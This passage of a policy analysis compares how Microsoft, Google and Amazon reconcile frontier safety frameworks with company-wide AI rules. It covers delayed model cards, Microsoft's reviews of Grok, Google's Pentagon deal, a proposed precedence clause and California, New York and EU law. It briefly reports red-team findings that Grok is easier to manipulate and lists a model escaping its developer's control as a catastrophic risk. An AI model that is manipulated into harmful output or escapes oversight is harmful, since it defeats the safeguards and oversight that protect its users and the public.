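A company can also release a model before publishing its documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the short document that describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

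A six-page card followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "meager", and TechCrunch noted that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

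Google's defence answers the charge that it skipped testing, but not the complaint about openness. People could use the model for three weeks before Google published even a sparse account of its risks. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce those risks if anyone can sign up. Under the definitions Google added to its framework in 2026, a release to the general public is clearly external, even if Google labels it experimental.

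Google has done better since. The Gemini 3 report came out with the model, and in October 2026 Google published a safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon. But its framework still doesn't require a public report at launch, and the disclosure section is mainly about telling governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. Google could make publication at launch a rule by adding one sentence: "We will publish our assessment no later than the day we release the model to the public."

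### Models from other developers

When Microsoft or Amazon uses another company's model, the original developer's frontier framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, usually governs the tests for dangerous abilities. Microsoft's and Amazon's own frameworks don't cover these models, except any that Microsoft fine-tunes heavily.

This matters more as outside models become a normal part of products. In February, Microsoft added models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to Foundry (Microsoft, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), Claude will be on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant uses both Claude and Amazon's own Nova models.

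The company hosting a model can check things that the developer can't, such as where customers' data goes. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that European organisations would be able to use Claude within the boundary that Microsoft sets for processing their data. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that in June Microsoft temporarily stopped its own employees from using Claude Fable 5 because it was worried that Anthropic's new data retention rules could expose sensitive information.

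The Fable 5 ban shows that a host will act quickly on a risk to its own secrets. It also points to a conflict between privacy and safety. A developer that keeps users' requests can search them later for signs of an attack, but those requests may contain a customer's source code or legal advice. If the developer can't see the requests, the host has to watch for misuse.

Microsoft's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard divides these duties between two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI technology that Microsoft builds, including applications that run on someone else's model. The new Deployer Chapter covers finished applications that Microsoft gets from other companies for its staff or for users of its websites and products.

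If Microsoft's human resources department bought another company's interview-scheduling assistant, the Deployer Chapter would apply. The department would have to read the developer's documentation, check whether the use was sensitive or restricted, and consider how people might misuse the assistant. It would also have to record the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead, plan for incidents, and train people who could override the system. If the department built its own assistant on Claude, the Developer Chapter would apply instead.

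Microsoft has yet to show how it applies the Deployer Chapter to another company's product. The four examples in that part of its transparency report are all Microsoft's own applications. One is GitHub Copilot, where Microsoft limits which AI models its engineers can use on more sensitive code. That precaution is useful, but a company usually knows less about software it buys from others and has less power to change it.

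A model that Microsoft sells on Foundry doesn't fit neatly into either chapter. The Developer Chapter covers the Foundry service because it is Microsoft's own platform, but an outside model sold there is neither Microsoft's model nor a finished application.

| Case | Frontier framework for the model | Host's company-wide rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model or Claude in Copilot | OpenAI's or Anthropic's | Microsoft's Developer Chapter |
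| Outside model that Microsoft fine-tunes heavily | The original developer's and Microsoft's | Microsoft's Developer Chapter |
| Outside application used by Microsoft staff | The model developer's, if it has one | Microsoft's Deployer Chapter |
| Grok sold on Foundry | xAI's | Microsoft reviews it, but the chapter is unclear |
| Claude in Alexa+ | Anthropic's | Amazon's responsible AI programme |
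| Claude sold on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's | Amazon's responsible AI programme, for the Bedrock service |

### Microsoft's reviews of Grok

Microsoft's review of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a host reviewing another company's model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, days after its chatbot posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft's red teamers tested the model throughout that month, and a source described some early reports as "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft offered a private preview instead of opening the model to every Foundry customer.

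The wider launch came in September. Microsoft promised "business-ready safety and control" in its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. It was more frank in the catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), where it said it had found the model "less aligned" than others it sold directly, more likely to produce harmful content and easier to manipulate. Microsoft told customers to use filters and to run their own tests before putting Grok 4 into a finished product.

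Later versions brought similar findings and stricter conditions:

- **Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026:** Microsoft added a safety prompt that customers can't turn off, as Moneypenny (2026) explained in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*.
- **Grok 4.2, May 2026:** The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, had eight fields that xAI hadn't filled in, including the model's architecture and a public summary of its data. The safety finding from Microsoft was about Grok 4.1.
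- **Grok 4.3:** In Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, the company called the model "less safe" than others it sold directly. It now required customers to use safety instructions and content filters, where it had earlier only recommended them, and warned that these would probably not remove every risk.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about a product it sells. Its review also led to changes, including a slower launch and a fixed safety prompt. But customers can't tell what result would have made Microsoft refuse a model altogether, and they had to guess from the Grok 4.2 entry whether the older finding still applied.

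Leaving further tests to customers has limits too. Many companies don't have red teamers, and a developer's terms can restrict testing by those that do. Microsoft's terms for Mistral models on Foundry forbid customers from bypassing the models' moderation or running vulnerability tests, so a customer that tested how easily a Mistral model could be tricked might break its contract.

The published Grok reviews cover harmful content and resistance to manipulation, but not how much the model could help someone build a weapon. If one of Microsoft's own models has a high rating for weapons, weak resistance to manipulation could block its release, but Microsoft's framework sets no such condition for models it only hosts. Microsoft could close much of that gap by refusing to host a frontier model until it had seen the developer's test results for dangerous abilities, and by telling customers whether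 the safeguards behind those results also work on Foundry.

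## Which rule prevails when both apply

A precedence rule settles which of two policies governs when they conflict. Commercial contracts often have one, such as a clause under which the main agreement prevails over its appendices. Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's frontier frameworks have none, and the companies don't mention one in their public accounts of their company-wide rules. An internal document may contain one, but outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they haven't seen.

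### The nearest substitutes

Google comes closest to explaining how its two sets of rules interact. The safeguards in its frontier framework address only the risks the framework lists, so Google notes that "other risk management and security considerations may result in more stringent mitigations". Company-wide rules can therefore add safeguards to a model. Google doesn't mention removing any, which suggests that company-wide rules can't weaken the framework. But the quoted passage only describes what may happen, so an employee couldn't use it to settle a dispute over which rule prevails.

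Google also writes that the framework enables deployment "consistent with our AI Principles". This could mean that the Principles rank higher, or only that Google believes the two fit together. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls the Principles "north star standards", which sounds like a higher rank but doesn't specify what to do when the framework conflicts with them.

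Microsoft tries to prevent conflicts between its Responsible AI Standard and its frontier framework. It says teams that follow the rebuilt Standard's requirements for models "arrive at the same expectations" as the framework. Engineers can therefore work from one set of instructions, but this depends on the two texts staying consistent. If Microsoft tightened the framework's cyber rules in March but didn't update the Standard until June, a team following the Standard could fall short of the framework for three months. Microsoft doesn't say which text the team should follow in that case.

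Amazon promises to incorporate its frontier safety framework into its company-wide governance programme, but that doesn't establish which rule prevails if two parts of the programme conflict.

### When the stricter rule wins

Most releases don't need a precedence rule. If each set of rules can only allow or forbid a release, the company needs permission under both, so the stricter set prevails.

| Company-wide rules | Frontier framework | Result | Example |
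|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Release | An office assistant with no dangerous abilities that has passed its product reviews |
| Allow | Forbid | No release | A helpful chemistry tutor that could also guide a beginner through making a nerve agent |
| Forbid | Allow | No release | A companion chatbot with an ordinary model that makes teenagers dependent on it |
| Forbid | Forbid | No release | A hacking tool that also leaks its users' personal data |

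Safeguards work the same way. If the framework requires a filter for weapons questions and a child safety policy requires age checks, the product gets both. If one rule requires a test every six months and another requires it every three, testing every three months satisfies both.

Applying both sets of rules only works if nobody treats permission under one set as approval for the whole release. Microsoft's wording is the clearest on this point, because its framework allows the release of models rated low or medium only in line with the company-wide requirements. Amazon's framework avoids the problem because it contains no permissions, only prohibitions.

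Google's wording is riskier. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable and allows its development and release. In context, Google means the severe and significant risks that the framework covers. But a manager who wanted to launch the companion chatbot in the third row could quote that rule as if it approved the launch. Google could prevent this by adding "for the purposes of this framework".

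### When following one rule breaks the other

The table doesn't help when one rule requires something that another forbids. Suppose a safety policy requires a company to keep users' messages for a year, and a privacy policy requires it to delete them after 30 days. No retention period satisfies both, and neither policy is simply stricter, because one sets a minimum and the other a maximum.

A company can often avoid such a conflict by not releasing the product, since many of these duties begin only at release. For example, a chatbot with no users has no messages to keep or delete. Delay is therefore a good first response, but it has drawbacks and doesn't resolve every conflict.

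When a company publishes test results, it can usually meet most of both its duty to be transparent and its duty to prevent misuse. Transparency is among Microsoft's principles, and its customer documentation can list the dangerous tasks that a model fails. But if a model can explain five of the six steps in making a toxin, naming the sixth would help customers understand the model's rating and would also tell someone trying to make the toxin what to look up elsewhere.

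Microsoft allows itself to leave out details that could create safety and security risks, so the sixth step should stay secret. It could still publish the rating, the kind of test and the number of steps the model failed, and show the rest to a government institute or a vetted evaluator. But Microsoft also allows itself to withhold commercially sensitive information, and a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it commercially sensitive. The company should therefore record the reason for each omission and let an outside evaluator check it.

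Monitoring users is harder to reconcile with privacy. The safeguards Google might use for a model with dangerous abilities include monitoring users, checking their identities and acting against accounts. A company can learn little from one question about a pathogen, but it may be able to detect a plan from 40 questions over three weeks. To see that pattern, it has to keep the messages and link them to one person, and privacy policies are meant to limit both.

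Microsoft gives more guidance on this conflict than most companies do. It weighs safety and security goals against legal and privacy considerations, but whatever it chooses must comply with "existing law and contractual agreements".

Suppose a drug company has a contract that prevents anyone at Microsoft from reading its requests. Microsoft has a new model that it can rate as medium risk only if staff review suspicious conversations. The contract rules out that review, and without that review the model is still high risk. To keep both promises, Microsoft can't offer the model to that customer until it finds another safeguard.

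Broad access is one of the companies' aims, so waiting doesn't resolve the conflict over access. Richardson and King write that responsibility is "also about enabling broad access" to AI tools, and Amazon says it wants to "democratize access" to AI's benefits. But Google treats small private releases as less risky than public ones, and Microsoft may offer a model with new abilities to trusted users first.

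A model that finds software flaws could be very useful to a village clinic with an old appointment system. If only 50 large companies can use the model, they will repair their software but the clinic won't. If everyone can use it, someone may use it to attack the clinic before the clinic has installed a repair.

The safeguard should come first here because it is a condition for release, whereas a company can work towards broad access gradually. The company should still pursue broad access, and could do so by setting a date to review the restriction and letting small organisations apply through a trade association. Otherwise a temporary limit could become a lasting advantage for its biggest customers.

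### Thresholds and balancing tests

Two rules can also conflict because they use different criteria. For example, one may set a capability threshold, based on whether a model can do something dangerous, while the other requires a balancing test of whether releasing the model would do more good than harm.

Suppose a company expects a model to bring $10 billion in public benefits but sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to cause $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so under a balancing test the company would release the model. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $20 billion and the company would hold the model back. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to be confident which figure is closer, and the people making the estimate may want to launch.

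A threshold requires the company to add safeguards if the model has the dangerous capability, without weighing the model's benefits. Because the threshold is rigid, it can hold back a model that would have done enormous good and let through a nearly useless one that falls just below it.

The frontier frameworks use other tests besides thresholds. Microsoft requires both a low or medium risk rating and marginal benefits that outweigh the residual risk. The balancing test can therefore block a model that the ratings would have allowed, but large benefits can't make up for a risk that is still high.

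Google's exception for open release works in the opposite direction. For each critical level, Google recommends a level of security for the model's weights. The framework offers three ways to meet this security condition:

- Google reaches the recommended security level.
- Google judges the existing security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what protects similar models.
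- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The third option gives the weights to everyone, including the people the recommended security is meant to keep out. This option is available even for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost as the team. Google recommends security level 4, the highest in the framework, for such a model and says the model should have "exceptional security".

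This exception has another limit, because Google must still find the residual risk acceptable before an external release. Google acknowledges that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, so a dangerous model should fail this test. But the decision again depends on what Google considers acceptable, and Google says safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation".

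The release test in Amazon's framework doesn't mention benefits. The framework requires "appropriate" safeguards, which leaves room for judgment, but it doesn't let Amazon argue that a profitable or useful model needs fewer of them.

It is unclear whether a company-wide principle of weighing benefits against risks could justify a release that a threshold would block. Google applies such a principle to defence work. According to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told staff that the main question was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks".

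A manager at Google might argue for releasing a model that can help attackers shut down a power grid, despite its weak safeguards, because electricity companies urgently need it to find their own flaws and the benefits therefore substantially exceed the risks. That argument might succeed if the AI Principles rank above the frontier framework. The better reading is that it fails, because Google mentions other considerations only as grounds for stricter safeguards, though it hasn't explicitly ruled the argument out. Microsoft's cumulative test and Amazon's plain prohibition leave much less room for the argument.

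### Google's weapons pledge

Google's long dispute over military work shows what can happen when a company removes a fixed prohibition and keeps a balancing test. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, recounts this history in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The dispute began with a rule for one business unit. DeepMind joined Google in 2014 on terms that, according to its co-founder Demis Hassabis, ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology.

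DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the lab's work. The board met only once, as TIME reported in August 2024, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles.

Google published those Principles in 2018, the year of its dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage and help the military find targets. Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026). The Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google DeepMind separately signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control.

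The 2018 Principles were looser than the terms DeepMind had reportedly won. They excluded some applications but let Google sell AI to armed forces for other purposes. They also let Google develop technology that might cause harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The exclusions applied regardless of that judgment, so the Principles ruled out a weapon designed to kill people even if Google thought it would do more good than harm.

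In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter opposing the company's contracts with military organisations. They cited reports about Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. They wanted the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, end military access to DeepMind's technology, and create a new body to prevent future military use.

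Google told TIME that it was complying with its Principles and that the Nimbus work was not directed at classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms. But several Google workers said that, for privacy reasons, the company had limited insight into what government customers did. If so, Google's privacy commitments made its rule on violence hard to enforce, because it couldn't reliably check whether those customers were following the terms.

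Google removed the weapons and surveillance prohibitions from its Principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. That left the balancing test as the main company-wide rule for deciding whether to take on military work.

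### Two decisions in 2026

Google made different decisions in two military cases in early 2026. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that in April Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse.

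The drone decision shows that a balancing test can still lead to a refusal. The reviewers were judging a specific product and could picture what it would do. The April agreement covered a huge range of uses, from translating documents to choosing targets. On a classified network, Google may never learn which of these uses the military has chosen, so it is hard to weigh their benefits and risks.

A Google spokesperson said that AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Turner argues that the agreement doesn't bind the military to this, because its wording is only "should not". A customer that may use Gemini for any lawful purpose can disregard Google's opinion if the use is legal.

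Google's frontier framework did not address the question. The company issued editions of it within days of three major events in the dispute, but none of those editions dealt with military customers.

| Date | Military work | Frontier framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Staff letter, dated 16 May | Version 1.0, 17 May |
| February 2025 | Google removes the weapons pledge, 4 February | Version 2.0, 4 February |
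| April 2026 | Google amends its Pentagon contract, 27 April | Version 3.1, 17 April |

Version 3.1 mentions governments as possible thieves of a model's weights and as authorities that Google might warn about a dangerous model, but not as customers who might use a model in war. The framework would still require safeguards if the Gemini model on a classified network had reached a critical level, because the Pentagon is outside Google. But a model without exceptional abilities can still summarise intercepted messages or sort aerial photographs, and an officer can use the results to decide whom to attack.

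### The arguments for and against the change

Google's leaders argue that companies should work with democratic governments because democracies need the best AI for their values to prevail. Hassabis told staff in January 2026 that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach to defence work. Much of that work has little to do with killing people. Google has discussed cybersecurity and protection against biological threats with governments, and a company that refused every military customer would withhold help with both.

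Keeping firm limits could also hurt a company. Anthropic refused to remove restrictions from its Pentagon contract, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a national security supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google had good reason to fear similar treatment.

The critics want different things. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that the UK employees who asked Google DeepMind in May to recognise two unions wanted the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October, objected more broadly to technology that makes it easier to escalate "the brutality of war". Biddle (2026) interviewed her about the decision in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

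Turner's position is narrower. His longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a 25-page proposal he sent to Hassabis before the deal. The proposal would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI employees each year if it had overruled that body. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

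Turner also objects to calling the balancing test a principle. He sees a principle as a commitment you make in advance so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. Google deleted two explicit prohibitions from its principles, though Hassabis has said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google may still apply the same values when it reviews a project, but its published rules are weaker because an employee can no longer point to a sentence that excludes weapons.

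Google's argument for working with democracies is a good reason to have military customers, but it doesn't explain why they need unrestricted use. Google could sell AI to the Pentagon for translation, logistics and cyber defence while excluding autonomous targeting. The pressure on Anthropic helps explain why Google didn't insist on such limits in April 2026, but it can't explain why Google had removed the pledge a year earlier.

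The employees had less influence than in 2018. More resigned over the summer and autumn, including a Google director in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), but Google kept the agreement.

### The higher rule or the more specific rule

Lawyers have two traditional ways to settle a conflict between rules. One gives priority to the rule from the higher body, so a national law prevails over a city bylaw. The other gives priority to the more specific rule, because whoever wrote it presumably had the situation in mind.

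Giving priority to the higher body's rules prevents a business unit from exempting itself. If a product team wrote a policy that allowed it to skip fairness tests, the company's Standard would prevail. But the higher body may be more exposed to commercial pressure, and its rules may be looser. At Google, a company-wide policy replaced the stricter terms that DeepMind had reportedly secured.

This method can also fail to give an answer. Microsoft's Standard and frontier framework both apply across the company, so neither clearly comes from a higher body. The answer is easier to guess at Google because Google issues the Principles and its AI lab publishes the framework. Amazon's framework becomes part of a larger programme, so the programme might rank above it, but Amazon doesn't say so.

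Letting the specific rule prevail makes better use of expertise. People who study biological weapons are more likely to write a sensible rule about them than people drafting principles for every product. A precise rule is also easier to test. But a detailed document can permit something that a general policy was meant to prevent. For example, Meta's chatbot rules allowed romantic conversations with children, even though Meta said its policies prohibited sexualised role play with minors.

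It isn't always clear which rule is more specific. If a 14-year-old asks a chatbot how to make an explosive, a weapons policy is more specific about the subject and a child safety policy is more specific about the user. The sensible answer is to apply both, so the chatbot should refuse to give instructions and respond in a way that suits a child who may be in trouble.

Neither method should therefore be able to cancel a prohibition. The stricter rule should determine whether a release can go ahead, and a company should need to rank two duties only when it can't meet both.

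### A model precedence clause

Each company could add something like this to both sets of rules:

1. We release a model or product only if our company-wide rules and our frontier framework both allow it. Approval under one is not approval under the other.
2. We apply every safeguard that either set requires. If they require different strengths of the same safeguard, we apply the stronger.
3. Expected benefits do not lift a prohibition or replace a required safeguard.
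4. If one set requires something that the other forbids, we delay or limit the release until we can comply with both.
5. If delay cannot resolve the conflict, a named senior officer who is not responsible for sales or launches decides within ten working days. The officer puts legal duties first, then preventing severe harm, then privacy and other individual rights, and then aims such as openness and broad access. We publish the decision and the reasons, leaving out only details that would help someone to cause harm.
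6. If neither set addresses a use that could seriously harm people, the same officer must approve it before we go ahead.
7. If we cannot see how a customer uses a model, we assess every use that the contract allows.

Under the third paragraph, Google would lose its exception for open release. If Google wants to keep it, it should decide in advance which dangerous abilities rule out open release, instead of weighing the benefits once it has a finished model and a launch date.

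Someone who values privacy could dispute the order in the fifth paragraph, fearing that a company might call every danger severe so it could read everyone's messages. The officer should have to identify a severe harm from the frontier framework's own list and explain why a less intrusive safeguard wouldn't work. Publishing the decision would also let outsiders see whether the exception was becoming routine.

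In the conflict over keeping messages, the company would first delay the launch and look for a compromise, such as keeping only conversations a filter had flagged. If the privacy policy ruled that out too, the officer would decide whether the risk was severe enough to justify an exception. In the clinic's case, the company could restrict access at first but would have to explain any decision to put safety ahead of broad access.

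Of the clause's paragraphs, the last would have made the biggest difference to the Pentagon agreement. Google would have had to consider Gemini's use in autonomous targeting and mass surveillance wherever the law and the contract allowed it, rather than assess Gemini only as a general office tool and leave other uses to the military. If the 2018 pledge had still been in force, the first and third paragraphs would have required Google to exclude the prohibited uses from the contract or refuse the deal.

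By April 2026 Google had removed that pledge. It could have completed the assessment, concluded that the benefits substantially exceeded the risks and signed the same agreement. A precedence clause can keep another rule from outweighing a prohibition, but it can't stop the company from deleting the prohibition.

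## How each set of rules is changed, checked and enforced

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each wrote both sets of rules for themselves and can rewrite them. Frontier frameworks have become harder to change quietly, because California and the EU now attach legal duties to them, and New York will from January 2027. These duties mostly don't apply to the company-wide rules, and the companies have published very little about how they amend those rules.

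### Who can change the rules

| Rules | Regular review | Who reviews a change | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's frontier framework | At least every 12 months | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Within 30 days of adoption, if the change is material |
| Google's frontier framework | At least once a year | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | No deadline |
| Amazon's frontier framework | At least once a year | Not specified | Not specified |
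| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | "Regularly" | No published procedure | No deadline |
| Google's AI Principles and Amazon's responsible AI programme | Not specified | No published procedure | No deadline |

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, must review every update to the frontier framework before Microsoft adopts it. Microsoft doesn't say whether she can reject an update. She also oversees the Responsible AI Standard, which should help keep the two documents consistent. But nobody outside the responsible AI programme has to agree before Microsoft weakens a rule.

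The 30-day deadline is firmer than the 2025 edition's promise to publish updates as Microsoft adopted them "where appropriate", but it still lets Microsoft apply a revised rule before publishing it. If Microsoft loosened its cyber threshold on 1 March, approved a model under the new wording on 10 March and published the revision on 30 March, outsiders would judge the model for almost three weeks by a rule that Microsoft had already dropped. Microsoft could avoid this by publishing a looser rule before applying it.

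Google reviews each year whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It promises an earlier review if it has reasonable grounds to doubt either. Checking whether Google followed the framework is more valuable, because a company can have an excellent framework and miss half the tests in it. However, Google sends the findings to governance bodies it doesn't name, and doesn't promise to publish them. A one-page annual summary would be enough to show how many models needed a full assessment, how many got one on time, and what Google did about the rest.

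### The Standard that outsiders can't read

Version 2, from June 2022, appears to be the newest full text of the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft has published. Microsoft has only described the rebuilt 2026 version. Its web page on responsible AI, *Principles and approach*, has a short entry for the Standard, without the text or a version number.

Microsoft's 2022 text shows the kind of detail outsiders are missing. For its goal on human oversight, Microsoft required teams to set release criteria and test a nearly finished system against them. If the system fell short, the team had to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until someone could close it. For example, a team might have required 90 percent of nurses to notice when a triage tool was wrong, and found that only 80 percent did. The team would have had to write a plan, but this requirement didn't forbid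 it from releasing the tool.

Version 2 was stricter when evidence showed that a system didn't work for one of its intended uses. The team had to either stop advertising that use and tell customers about the problem, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether either rule survived the 2026 rewrite. Microsoft says it will update the new requirements regularly in response to changes in technology and regulation, and to feedback from its teams. Regular updates are sensible for subjects such as agents, where a rule can be out of date within months, but they also mean that Microsoft could change a requirement several times between two transparency reports without readers noticing.

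Microsoft published 27 pages of requirements in 2022, and it could do the same for later versions of the Standard, listing the changes each time. It could reasonably keep the engineering guidance private, since detailed instructions could help an attacker.

### What the law requires of a frontier framework

Laws in California and the EU already apply to frontier frameworks, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act closely follows it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is an accepted way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have signed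 it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Give regulators the full text, and publish a summary where needed to manage risk |
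| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Changes | Publish material ones within 30 days, with a justification | Publish material ones within 30 days, with a justification | Send regulators the new text within five working days, with a change log |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
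| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws place these framework duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, security for unreleased weights, internal governance, and dangers from the company's own use of its models. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the dangers from this internal use, normally every three months.

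SB 53 would also have changed some of the cases in earlier sections had it been in force. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, saying the release was experimental. SB 53 makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a release that anyone could use would be hard to fit within that exception.

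A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it cannot leave out a result just because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years.

The rule on changes is the weak point because the law doesn't define a "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company itself first decides whether it has to explain a change. If Microsoft replaced "meaningful" with "substantial" in a threshold, it could call this an edit for clarity, while a critic could argue that the new wording let more dangerous models through.

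A company must review its framework every year but update it only "as appropriate", so Amazon's February 2025 wording could still be lawful if Amazon had reviewed it and found nothing to change.

### New York's amendments and the federal challenge

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers will still have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

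New York will have more power than California to fill in the details of its law through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state Department of Financial Services' broad authority to write rules and enforce the Act. The department could use this authority to explain which changes to a framework are material. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also require large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

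Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could override the state law.

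The fines differ greatly in size. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $282 billion, so a 3 percent EU fine would be almost $8.5 billion. Microsoft takes in California's maximum fine for one violation in under two minutes. The state laws will probably influence these companies more through publicity and the risk of an official investigation than through fines.

### Which promises a state could enforce

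It can now be illegal for a company to break its own frontier framework, even if nobody gets hurt. This is the largest difference between the two sets of rules, but it doesn't apply equally to all three companies or to every part of their frameworks.

Google is very probably a large frontier developer, given the scale of the Gemini models, although it doesn't publish their training compute. Microsoft may not be one. Before reinforcement learning, MAI-Thinking-1 had used an estimated 7 percent of the compute needed to qualify, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed a larger model of its own. If it has neither trained nor started to train a model above that threshold, California can't penalise it for breaking its own framework.

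SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later modifications when determining whether a model is above the threshold. If Microsoft lightly fine-tuned another company's model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result would be a frontier model. But whether Microsoft counted as a frontier developer would depend on how much computing power "the person has used". Microsoft would have used very little, so the wording suggests it would not be one.

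California's statute counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but it requires a framework only for the developer's own frontier models. A sister company such as Waymo therefore doesn't need a framework just because Google does. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the required framework as "enterprise-wide", which is broader than what the statute requires.

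There is also a question about which parts of a framework are enforceable. Both states define a frontier framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
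- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

The companies' frameworks cover more than the list does. The hospital-hacking model in the section on release reviews would help a human attacker, and the second category might not apply if that person directed each step. The list also omits harmful manipulation. Google's tracked levels for weapons cover harm that is significant but not severe, which could mean fewer than 50 casualties.

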